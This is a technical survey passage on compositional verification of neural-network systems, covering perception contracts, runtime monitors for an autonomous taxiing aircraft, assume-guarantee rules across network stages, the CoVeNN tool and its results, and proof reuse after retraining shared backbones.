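The full assumption refers to the aircraft's true states, which aren't available during operation. For a runtime monitor, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute another assumption that refers only to the network's estimates.

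Hiding information can make the assumption stricter but never looser. In step 3, the monitor's state becomes the set of all situations that fit the estimates so far. If the next estimate would be dangerous in just one of them, the monitor has to reject it, even if the aircraft is really in another. In some systems, the monitor would reject every sequence of estimates, which would make it useless.

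The taxiing model mostly avoids this problem because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command has exactly one effect. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can compute where the aircraft is without relying on the estimates being correct. This also keeps the monitor small. It has 7 states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, while M1 has 99. With 101 position intervals instead of 3, the assumption has 301 states and M1 has 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would give a command several possible effects, and the monitor would have to reject more estimates.

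To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers added the measured error rates to the model and analysed it with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. They confirmed that the monitored system never violates the safety properties and calculated the probability of at least one alarm within n steps. As n grows, this probability tends to 1 for both versions of TaxiNet examined, though much more slowly for the more accurate one. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the error rates above give a 26% chance of a forbidden estimate.

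In the model, these alarms are not false, because the monitor has access to the aircraft's actual position and rejects an estimate only if the resulting command would break a safety property. Without the monitor, the modelled aircraft would eventually leave the taxiway or turn too far. The monitor prevents this by aborting the run, which suits an aircraft that can stop on the ground but not one that is about to land. The error rates are also only estimates from a finite set of images, which later work on the taxiing system accounts for with confidence intervals.

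### The quotient of two contracts

The theory of contracts has its own operation for finding the specification of a missing part. Suppose the whole system should satisfy the contract C = (A, G), and an existing component has the contract C1 = (A1, G1). The quotient C/C1 is the least demanding contract for the missing component, which means that any contract C2 with C1 ⊗ C2 ≼ C refines it. For saturated contracts it is

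C/C1 = (A ∩ G1, (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1)).

The missing component may assume whatever the outside world provides and whatever the existing component guarantees. It must ensure that the system's guarantee and the existing component's assumption both hold.

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) implements the quotient operation. It eliminates the variables outside the interface, as it does for composition, so the contract it returns may be stricter than the exact quotient but still completes the system.

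One of their examples is a car approaching a crosswalk. An object detector decides whether there is a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the car has a separate controller for each case. The system contract covers distances d from 1 to 10 and requires the car to satisfy the safety property for pedestrians with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). Let r be the detector's true-positive rate, the share of pedestrians it recognises as pedestrians. The controller's contract assumes r ≥ 0.6 and guarantees a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622. Setting this guarantee against the requirement gives

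r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and r ≥ 0.6.

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and 70% at distance 5. From about 6.7 onwards, the only requirement is the controller's own minimum of 60%. Developers already measure such rates on test sets, so they can check this contract the same way. However, a rate is an average, and a test set with few night scenes would support only a weak conclusion about driving at night.

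### Perception contracts

The methods of Păsăreanu and colleagues and of Incer and colleagues derive what the network must do without examining its actual behavior. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois also used the network's actual errors to choose among the contracts that would keep the system safe.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an early version of this approach, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) replaced the network with a function M that assigns a set of estimates to every true state. They fitted the centre of each set to the network's outputs in a simulator, then analysed the controller's code to find the largest set around that centre that still keeps the vehicle safe. The vehicle is safe with M by construction, so they then had to measure how often the network's actual outputs fell inside the sets M assigns. In some conditions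 more than 90% did, but in parts of the state space M matched the network poorly.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) developed the general theory. It starts with a controller and an invariant that proves the controller safe under perfect perception. A perception contract is a set of pairs (g, ĝ) of a true value g and an estimate ĝ. For every pair in the contract and every state in the invariant with true value g, the invariant must still hold after the controller acts on ĝ. If the camera and network produce only estimates allowed by the contract in every reachable state, and the model of the surroundings covers everything the real surroundings can do, then the real system is safe, by induction over time.

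The permitted error depends on the situation. A car in the middle of its lane tolerates a larger error than a car at the edge. The choice of invariant also matters, because an invariant that works for perfect perception may leave no room for errors. Astorga and colleagues first required that no step take their simulated car further from a perfectly centred and aligned position. Close to the centre line, even a tiny error can put the estimated position on the wrong side of the line, and the controller then steers the car away from the centre. No realistic network can avoid this, and it does no harm, so they relaxed the invariant near the centre. They had divided the possible positions and headings into 40 regions, and the change raised the number in which every sampled estimate preserved the invariant from 22 to 30.

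Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, so they built a program that finds them. A learner proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs observed so far. A constraint solver then looks for an accepted pair that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it as a counterexample and tries again. They used 24,144 simulated camera images and an existing lane-detection network, LaneNet. The program found a contract in all 40 regions for speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s when it used the more expressive of two types of decision tree.

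The solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples, which the proposed contract already excluded. The researchers then accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof. On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts for the relaxed invariant correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates more than 99.8% of the time in the 30 safe regions and between 80% and 89% of the time in the other regions.

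A contract can also reveal an error before it has consequences. In one simulated scene, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detects only two. The controller acts as if the car were in the left lane and keeps steering towards the middle of the road. At low speed the invariant still holds after this step, so a monitor that checks only the invariant would miss the error. The perception contract has to preserve the invariant at every speed in the model, so it excludes this estimate, which breaks the invariant at higher speeds. But checking the contract requires the car's true position, so it can only be done in simulators and on test tracks with extra sensors.

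### Proving one half and measuring the other

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, divide the definition into two conditions. Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the perception system produces in state x under environmental conditions e. M is a perception contract for a requirement R if it satisfies

conformance: o(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in X̃ and every e in Ẽ;

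correctness: the system with M in place of o always stays within R.

Here X̃ must contain every state that the real system can reach. But the reachable states depend on the perception system's errors, which the contract is supposed to describe. Li and colleagues resolve this apparent circularity by starting with a very rough X̃ that is certainly large enough, fitting M on it, and then computing the much smaller set of states that the system can reach with M.

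If this smaller set lies inside X̃, an induction can confirm that X̃ was large enough. The system starts in X̃. As long as it is there, the estimate conforms to M, so the computation covered the next state, which therefore also lies in X̃.

Software can prove correctness, since it involves only M, the controller and the dynamics. Conformance is different. Astorga and colleagues explain that nobody can prove it, because there is no formal description of the images that a camera might capture in a given state. Li and colleagues measure it on samples instead. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

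p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This requires about 34,500 samples for a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.1%. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but their algorithm fits M to the same samples, so fresh test data provide better evidence.

When the correctness proof fails, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups and removes environmental conditions in which perception is poor. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 kilometres away, varying the ambient light and the sun's angle. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a set of conditions and a contract that is correct for them, with a measured conformance of 92.4%. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under these conditions, but failed in 8 of 10 landings under the excluded ones. The excluded conditions included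 some sun angles at which glare hid the runway's features from the network even though the ambient light was close to normal.

In a second case study, a simulated drone had to fly through a series of gates, and conformance was only 72.4%. The drone still succeeded in all 20 flights under the conditions the algorithm had accepted, and it failed in 19 of 20 flights under the other conditions.

These results are good evidence that the method finds the conditions in which a vision system works. They are weaker evidence for the proof, which applies only to landings where every estimate conforms to the contract. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of roughly 30,000 estimates conformed, which leaves an average of about 14 violations per landing. Most likely the aircraft still succeeded because the errors were small or brief enough for the controller to correct, and a contract about single estimates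 can't express this.

Conformance also changes with the weather and the light, so one figure for all conditions can hide large differences. Three of the four researchers behind the 2023 TaxiNet study later co-wrote a paper that addresses changing conditions directly, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). It cites the size of perception networks and hard-to-quantify changes in the environment as the main obstacles to verification, and proposes a probabilistic framework built around separate scenarios. The TaxiNet study, by contrast, aimed for guarantees without probabilities.

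### From an estimate back to the truth

A perception contract gives the permitted estimates for each true state, but a vehicle in operation has only the estimate and needs the possible true states. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore trained a small neural network to turn each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalised ellipsoids for missing the true value and for being large. Without the size penalty, the network could have avoided all misses by always returning an ellipsoid big enough to contain every possible value.

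They tested this on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a pad. Its perception program located the pad from a printed marker, without a neural network, and most of its errors arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronised. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted into a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box. Otherwise it moved and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 attempts, while the same program without the learned ellipsoids succeeded in only 1 of 10.

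The ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of test measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's delay by raising its buffer size from 1 to 5, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. The learned contract relied on an unstated assumption about the camera's delay, and a change to another component made that assumption false.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used the same idea to correct perception errors while a car is driving. They define the preimage of a perception contract as

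M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

the set of all true states in which the estimate y would be permitted. If the perception system conforms to M, this set contains the true state. A correction program selects the riskiest state in the set that still lies within the invariant, and gives the controller the estimate that perfect perception would produce there. If the car ahead could be anywhere between 10 and 20 metres away, for example, the controller acts as if it were at 10.

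Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if, among other conditions, conformance holds and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for braking but doubtful for steering, because a left turn that saves a car at the right edge of its lane would push a car near the left edge out of it. The researchers measure risk by how close the car is to an unsafe state, using weights they chose by trial and error.

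They trained a Bayesian neural network instead of computing M⁻¹ from an existing contract. The network's weights are random, so repeated queries give a range of possible states. They tested the method in 54 simulated driving scenarios, which combined three roads, six types of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With real perception networks, it was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. The correction kept those 9 safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe, a recovery rate of 73%. In the recovered scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

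On test data, the computed set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe and found that the true state had fallen outside the set in all of them.

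## Composition rules for networks in sequence

A contract derived from the rest of the system specifies what the network must do, but someone still has to prove that the network does it. If the network is large, a verifier may run out of time or memory before it finishes. One remedy is to split the network into stages and prove a smaller claim about each. The same approach works for separate networks that run in sequence, such as one that finds a runway's corners in an image and another that computes a position from them.

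Let N1 be the first stage and N2 the second, and write N2 ∘ N1 for the whole. The sequential rule is

from ⟨A, N1, I⟩ and ⟨I, N2, G⟩, infer ⟨A, N2 ∘ N1, G⟩.

The intermediate condition I restricts the values that pass from N1 to N2. If an input x satisfies A, then N1(x) satisfies I by the first premise, so N2(N1(x)) satisfies G by the second. This argument works for networks of any size or architecture, as long as the deployed weights are the ones for which the premises were proved. It isn't circular, because N2's output doesn't flow back into N1. For a network with more stages, one applies the rule again at each boundary.

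The hard part is finding I. Let N1(A) be the set of outputs that N1 produces from inputs satisfying A, and let N2⁻¹(G) be the set of intermediate values from which N2 satisfies G. Both premises are true exactly when

N1(A) ⊆ I ⊆ N2⁻¹(G).

The set on the right is the weakest assumption for N2. If the whole network has the property, the left set lies inside the right one, so a suitable I always exists. But an exact description of either set may need a separate piece for every combination of active and inactive neurons, and each added neuron can double the number of combinations. A verifier therefore needs an I that fits between the two sets and has a short description. The usual choice is a box, which gives each intermediate value its own lower and upper bound.

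### Why separate bounds can fail

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1. Its first stage computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its second stage computes y = h1 + h2 − 1, and the guarantee to prove is y ≥ 0.

Neither sum is negative for these inputs, so ReLU changes nothing and y = 2x1. The true range of y is [0, 2], and the guarantee holds.

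A two-stage proof of this property fails if I is a box. Both h1 and h2 take every value from 0 to 2, so the tightest possible box is [0, 2] for each. Over this box, y ranges from −1 (at h1 = h2 = 0) to 3, so the second premise is false.

No input produces h1 = h2 = 0, because h1 is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h2 is 1. The box loses this connection between h1 and h2, and tighter bounds on the individual neurons can't restore it because the bounds are already exact. Since h1 + h2 = 2x1 + 1, the sum is always at least 1, and adding the inequality h1 + h2 ≥ 1 to the box restores the connection and makes both premises true. Proving y ≤ 2 as well requires a second inequality, h1 + h2 ≤ 3.

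Some verifiers keep such relations automatically. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool built around star sets. A star set contains all points of the form

c + α1v1 + … + αmvm,

where c and the v's are fixed vectors and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In the example, the possible values of (h1, h2) are exactly

(0, 1) + α1(1, 1) + α2(1, −1), with α1 and α2 between 0 and 1.

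The second stage turns this into y = 2α1, and the lower bound of 0 is immediate. The analysis gets harder when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because the tool then has to split the set in two or approximate it with an additional coefficient. Exact analysis can take time exponential in the number of such neurons.

### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

A simpler way to compose stages uses one number for each. L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f if

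‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′, so that f stretches distances by a factor of at most L. If N1 has constant L1 and N2 has constant L2, then N2 ∘ N1 has constant L1L2. This is the sequential rule applied to pairs of executions, where I is the condition that two intermediate vectors differ by at most L1 times the distance between the inputs.

Suppose distance in the example means the largest change in any coordinate. Changing both inputs by ε can change h1 by 2ε, so L1 = 2, and L2 = 2 for the same reason. The product is 4, but the true constant is 2 because y = 2x1. At the centre of the input square, where both inputs are ½, y is 1. Every input is within ½ of the centre, so the product bounds y by 1 ± 4 × ½, or [−1, 3], the same range the box gives.

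With ordinary Euclidean distance, each stage has the constant √2, and the product is exactly 2. The corners of the input square are about 0.71 from its centre, so the bound on y is [−0.41, 2.41], which is still too wide. A picture of the (h1, h2) plane explains all of these results. The true values fill a diamond with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Euclidean bound replaces the diamond with the disc through its corners, and the box bound replaces it with the square around that disc. Both the disc and the box contain points with h1 + h2 < 1, but the diamond does not.

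Euclidean distance looks better here only because there are two inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if each may change by ε, the Euclidean distance can reach about 55ε. With the largest-change distance, the tightest box at a cut is never looser than the Lipschitz bound, because the box covers only the inputs that A allows, while the Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst behaviour anywhere in the input space. The overestimates in the Lipschitz constants also multiply across stages. Ten stages with a constant of 2 each have a product of 1,024, so for a pixel change of 1/255 the bound on the output change is about 4, which does not constrain a score between 0 and 1.

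Lipschitz constants still have two advantages over boxes. They apply around every input, which suits robustness properties that compare two executions. When one stage changes, only that stage's constant needs recomputing.

### How CoVeNN finds the intermediate condition

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that automates the search for I. CoVeNN cuts a network into stages and passes each to an existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or αβ-CROWN.

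These verifiers compute a lower bound on a quantity that must not be negative, such as the score of the correct label minus that of another label. To do this quickly, they replace each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a simple region that contains its graph. If the bound is negative, they split the problem into one case where some ReLU is on and one where it is off, and compute a new bound for each. Both verifiers run on GPUs, whose memory fills up as networks get deeper.

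A cut is a set of intermediate values that every path from input to output passes through. In a residual network, shortcuts carry values past several layers, so a cut in the middle of a shortcut must include the shortcut's values too. CoVeNN gives priority to cuts at the start of a layer, because verifiers can handle the resulting pieces, and to cuts that few values cross, because this keeps the dimension of I low. It also gives priority to late cuts and to the largest stages the verifier can manage. The verifier can track relations between neurons within a stage, but CoVeNN's I is always a box, so those relations are lost at each cut, and using fewer cuts loses less information.

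The paper's example is a small network with two inputs, x1 from −2 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second. CoVeNN splits the network into two stages, with two values passing from the first to the second. It begins with coarse bounds from a quick pass of the verifier, [−5, 5] for one value and [−10, 10] for the other. The first stage provably satisfies these bounds, but they are too wide to prove the property in the second stage.

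CoVeNN then searches for inputs that push each intermediate value as low and as high as possible, and gets sampled bounds of [−2, 2] and [−4, 4]. Every correct box must contain these ranges, because real inputs reach them. They are probably too narrow to be correct themselves, since the search may have missed more extreme inputs. So CoVeNN guesses a box between the two. The general formula for a lower bound is

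L = Lₛ − F(Lₛ − Lₒ),

where Lₛ is the sampled bound, Lₒ is the coarse one, and F is a number between 0 and 1. The formula for upper bounds mirrors it. In the example the guess is [−3, 3] and [−5, 5].

The verifier fails to prove this guess, but the attempt still produces a usable bound. To test whether a value Y is at least −3, the verifier computes a lower bound on Y + 3. If that bound is −1 instead of the required 0, the verifier has still proved that Y is at least −4. CoVeNN uses such bounds to repair its guess, and the repaired box, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], is narrow enough for the second stage. In larger networks, CoVeNN does this for the neurons with the widest ranges, stage by stage, for up to four rounds.

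The verifier has checked every box that CoVeNN relies on, so CoVeNN's proofs are sound if the verifier is. The method is not complete, however. In the y ≥ 0 example, if CoVeNN cut between the network's two stages, no number of rounds would produce a proof, because even the tightest box is too wide.

### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. Four were residual networks that classify small images, and their properties require the label to stay the same under small changes to the pixels. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and their properties require the reconstruction to stay close to the original. Each attempt had up to an hour on a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

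CoVeNN verified 95 of the 140 properties using NeuralSAT as its verifier. On whole networks, NeuralSAT alone verified 14 and αβ-CROWN verified 11. The final abstract of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes the improvement as nearly sevenfold, and the conference slides also give the totals of 95 and 14. The figure of 11 and the breakdown by network come from the version submitted for review.

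| Network | Layers | CoVeNN | CoVeNN without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
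| Total | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The column without refinement shows the results of cutting the network when CoVeNN stops after the coarse bounds. For the 110-layer network, coarse bounds were enough for all 13 properties that CoVeNN verified. For the autoencoders, nearly all the gain came from refinement. CoVeNN verified 83 properties when it tightened 64 neurons per round and 95 when it tightened 128. With 256, it verified only 91 or 92 because the extra checks used up the hour.

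Every tool in the study failed to settle the same 42 properties. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, so the networks may well have these properties. CoVeNN can't disprove a property, since it returns only "proved" or "unknown". It also doesn't yet use failed proofs of the last stage to work out which bounds to tighten, though Duong and colleagues plan to add this. On the deep autoencoder, refinement was still running at the time limit for 15 of the 20 properties.

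A separate comparison in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* suggests that memory accounts for much of the gain. On residual networks with 3, 6 and 9 blocks, which fit into 24 GB, NeuralSAT alone and CoVeNN both verified 6, 5 and 9 of ten properties, respectively. With 12 blocks, both ordinary verifiers ran out of memory on all ten properties, while CoVeNN verified 7, then 8 with 18 blocks and 6 with 36. A larger GPU would presumably let the ordinary verifiers catch up on some of these networks, but more memory alone may not be enough. When the researchers moved the failed problems to a CPU with 128 GB of RAM, the operating system stopped the verifiers, or a single pass took more than half an hour.

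The ratio of nearly seven also depends on the choice of problems, because Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for networks that existing tools could not handle. A set of smaller networks would have shown no gain. More importantly, cutting a 110-layer network into only three stages still left bounds tight enough to prove 13 of 20 properties.

### The scale of current verification

The two verifiers inside CoVeNN, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, are strong baselines. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that they came first and second, respectively, in the field's annual competition. The competition's residual networks for images, which give an idea of what verifiers can attempt, have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters. CoVeNN's 110-layer network is much deeper but has only about 700,000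 parameters.

The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty here, since some of the network's properties allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are much harder to verify. The αβ-CROWN team contributed two small transformer image classifiers to the competition. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

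Several of the competition's problems consist of two networks in sequence, which the verifiers analyse as one. In one problem, a generator network draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. A controller network then uses the picture to steer. Joining the networks leaves four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the verifier can keep relations that would be lost if the picture were described only by separate bounds on each pixel. Joining them is usually the better choice when the combined network fits into memory, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw.

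Another problem in the competition covers only the second of two networks in sequence. A language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether it asks a chatbot if it is human. The designers rewrote each sentence in many ways that preserve its meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. Verifiers then try to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout the box, which is the second premise of the sequential rule. Nobody has proved the first premise, that every such rewriting lands in the box, so the conclusion doesn't extend to sentences.

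Verifiers that handle whole networks are also improving. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to discard parts of a problem that need no further work, which in some cases removes 96% of the subproblems. The αβ-CROWN team used this method in the 2025 competition. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) also cites recent work that extracts subnetworks around an internal representation and verifies them separately.

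Tumlin and colleagues relax the condition that weights stay fixed. Their tool can prove a property for all weights within small intervals, which covers the rounding errors from storing a network at lower precision. In a test on handwritten digits, they let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2% of the layer's weight range, roughly the effect of storing them in 8 bits. The tool verified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method verified 13. Retraining usually changes weights much more than this, so an intermediate condition may no longer hold afterward. For networks too large for exact analysis, the tool provides sample-based guarantees that hold only with some probability.

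All of these proofs depend on the verifier being correct, and a proof about a chain of stages needs every one of the verifier's answers to be correct. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes problems with well-hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also cause errors. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verification methods and the soundness of their implementations.

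### Joining a network's proof to the rest of the system

Verification can be divided similarly between a network and the machine it controls. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of NNCSs* (2023) checks a proposed invariant for a neural network controlled system (NNCS) by treating the controller network and its environment separately. This took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons each. Checking the whole system at once took more than an hour for every network tested that was larger than two layers of 56 neurons each.

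Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, extended a language called Vehicle to connect the two halves of such a proof. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world, and Φ the safety requirement. The engineer looks for a condition ψ on the network that makes both parts of this formula true:

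ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

An automatic verifier proves the first part. The second part doesn't involve the network's weights, so a person can prove it in an interactive theorem prover such as Coq. Vehicle translates a single statement of ψ for both the verifier and the prover, which removes the risk that the two parts use slightly different conditions.

In their first case study, a car has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading s and the previous one s′, and outputs a change in velocity c. The condition ψ is

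if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2s − s′| < 1.25.

It is possible to see where these numbers come from. Call the quantity between the last pair of bars e. Substituting c = −2s + s′ + e into the car's equations of motion cancels its velocity and the accumulated wind, and its next position becomes

(change in wind) − 2(latest sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + e.

The first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in size, and the fourth is less than 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the middle of the road. Its next reading is then below 3.25, which satisfies the network's assumption for the following step. By induction, the car never leaves the road. Tools that analyse the network and physics together usually give guarantees for a limited number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred.

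The second case study is a device that doses a drug. Its network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and takes as input the drug's concentration in the blood and four facts about the patient. ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose stay below a safe limit. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq (formerly Coq) that if the network satisfies ψ and each dose comes after the previous ones have peaked, the concentration never exceeds the limit. The proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood.

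The theorem prover doesn't check the part of the proof about the network. Vehicle passes that part to the prover as an axiom, so anyone who relies on the result must also trust Vehicle and the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues expect verifiers that output checkable proofs to close this gap.

The formula doesn't depend on how ψ(N) is proved, so a tool like CoVeNN could in principle prove it for a much larger network. But both case studies use inputs with a clear meaning, such as a position or a concentration. For a network that takes camera images as input, writing ψ would again require a description of which images show what.

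## Composition rules for tasks that share a backbone

A self-driving car has to find other vehicles, the drivable part of the road and the lane lines in the same camera image, many times a second. Running a separate network for each task takes a lot of computing power, so engineers often build one network that branches. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of activations, and a smaller head for each task turns these into an answer. Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani (2026), in *AurigaNet*, describe a typical example with one shared encoder and three heads, for traffic objects, drivable area and lane lines. Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise a weighted sum of the three tasks' errors:

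L = γ1 L_objects + γ2 L_area + γ3 L_lanes.

Two heads are enough to derive the composition rule. Let B be the backbone, H1 and H2 the heads, and R a condition on the backbone's output. The rule is

from ⟨A, B, R⟩, ⟨R, H1, G1⟩ and ⟨R, H2, G2⟩, infer ⟨A, (H1 ∘ B, H2 ∘ B), G1 and G2⟩.

The proof applies the sequential rule once to each of the two heads, with R as the intermediate condition. The backbone is usually the largest part of the network, and it needs only one proof no matter how many heads use its output.

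### One condition for both heads

In a sequence, each intermediate condition has to suit only the next stage. R has to suit both heads at once:

B(A) ⊆ R ⊆ H1⁻¹(G1) ∩ H2⁻¹(G2).

The small network from the previous section can serve as a backbone. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and it computes h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 + 1. Head 1 computes y = h1 + h2 − 1, and head 2 computes z = h1 − h2 + 1. Each head must guarantee that its output is not negative. Both guarantees hold because y = 2x1 and z = 2x2.

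Head 1 requires h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Suppose R consists of this inequality and the bounds 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 2. This R is enough for head 1, but it allows h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, which gives z = −1. Adding head 2's requirement, h1 − h2 ≥ −1, to R makes all three premises true.

When the backbone's weights are fixed, adding a second head doesn't make the first head's proof harder. If the backbone satisfies a condition R1 that is sufficient for head 1's proof and a condition R2 that is sufficient for head 2's, then "R1 and R2" is sufficient for both. The heads compete only during training, when the same weights must produce features that suit both.

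The rule also doesn't establish how the two heads' outputs relate. A route planner might need the lane lines to lie inside the drivable area, but G1 and G2 each describe only one head's output. To prove such a property, the engineer has to treat the heads as one component with a combined output. Analysing them separately would pair head 1's output for one feature vector with head 2's output for another, and no image produces that pair.

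### Retraining the backbone

Suppose the developers retrain the backbone to give head 1 a larger safety margin, and h2 becomes x1 − x2 + 2. Then y = 2x1 + 1, and its minimum rises from 0 to 1. Head 2 is unchanged, but its output is now z = 2x2 − 1, which is negative whenever x2 is below ½. The triple ⟨R, H2, G2⟩ is still true, but the premise about the backbone fails because the backbone's outputs no longer satisfy R. Testing only task 1 would show the larger margin and miss the negative values of z.

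Even if G2 still holds after retraining, the old proof does not support it until someone proves the first premise for the new backbone B′. That may be the only new proof needed, because if ⟨A, B′, R⟩ holds for the old R, both heads' proofs remain valid.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) develops this kind of reuse for the layers of a single network. The original proof stores a set for each layer that contains all the values the layer can produce. After fine-tuning (further training that starts from the existing weights), a verifier checks whether each new layer still maps its stored input set into the next stored set. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the verifier computes a larger set for that layer and propagates it through the later layers until the result fits inside a stored set. If the result never fits, the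 old proof may be of no use.

They tried this on a one-tenth-scale car whose network turns a camera image into the next point to steer towards. Checking each of four successive fine-tuned versions took 4% to 38% of the original verification time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks, and the safety property held each time.

Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning and verified only the layers after them, largely because the available tools couldn't handle the full network. The experiment therefore covers a retrained head on a frozen backbone, which is the easier case. They set bounds on the convolutional layers' outputs by recording the range of values on their data and adding a buffer, but did not prove that the outputs would stay within those bounds. Instead, they used a monitor to catch values outside the range. When the monitor found some, they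 widened the range and repeated the proof in 0.2% to 5% of the original time.

Other methods reuse different parts of a proof. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) verifies a set of values at an intermediate layer once, then reuses the result for every input region that the network maps into that set. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the proof for an updated network from the case distinctions that worked for the old one. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses stored certificates during retraining so that the new network keeps the verified properties. Its running examples are a collision-avoidance network and a handwritten-digit classifier, both far smaller than a driving network's backbone.

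### Interference between tasks

Training all the heads together from the start doesn't remove the competition. Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of the two tasks' errors with respect to the backbone's weights, so that each points in the direction in which that error rises fastest. A small training step of size η changes the first task's error by about

−η(γ1‖g1‖² + γ2 g1·g2).

The second task helps the first if g1 and g2 point in similar directions, but if they are sufficiently opposed, the step increases the first task's error even though the weighted sum falls. When one task ends up worse because of another, researchers call it interference, or negative transfer.

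Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, cite a clear example from driving. YOLOP, an earlier network for the same three tasks as AurigaNet, did worse than single-task training on every measure except recall, the share of real objects that it detects. Their own network places small adapters between the shared features and the decoders that produce the answers. Each adapter computes task-specific features, and a gate mixes them with the shared ones:

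output = shared + gate × (task-specific − shared).

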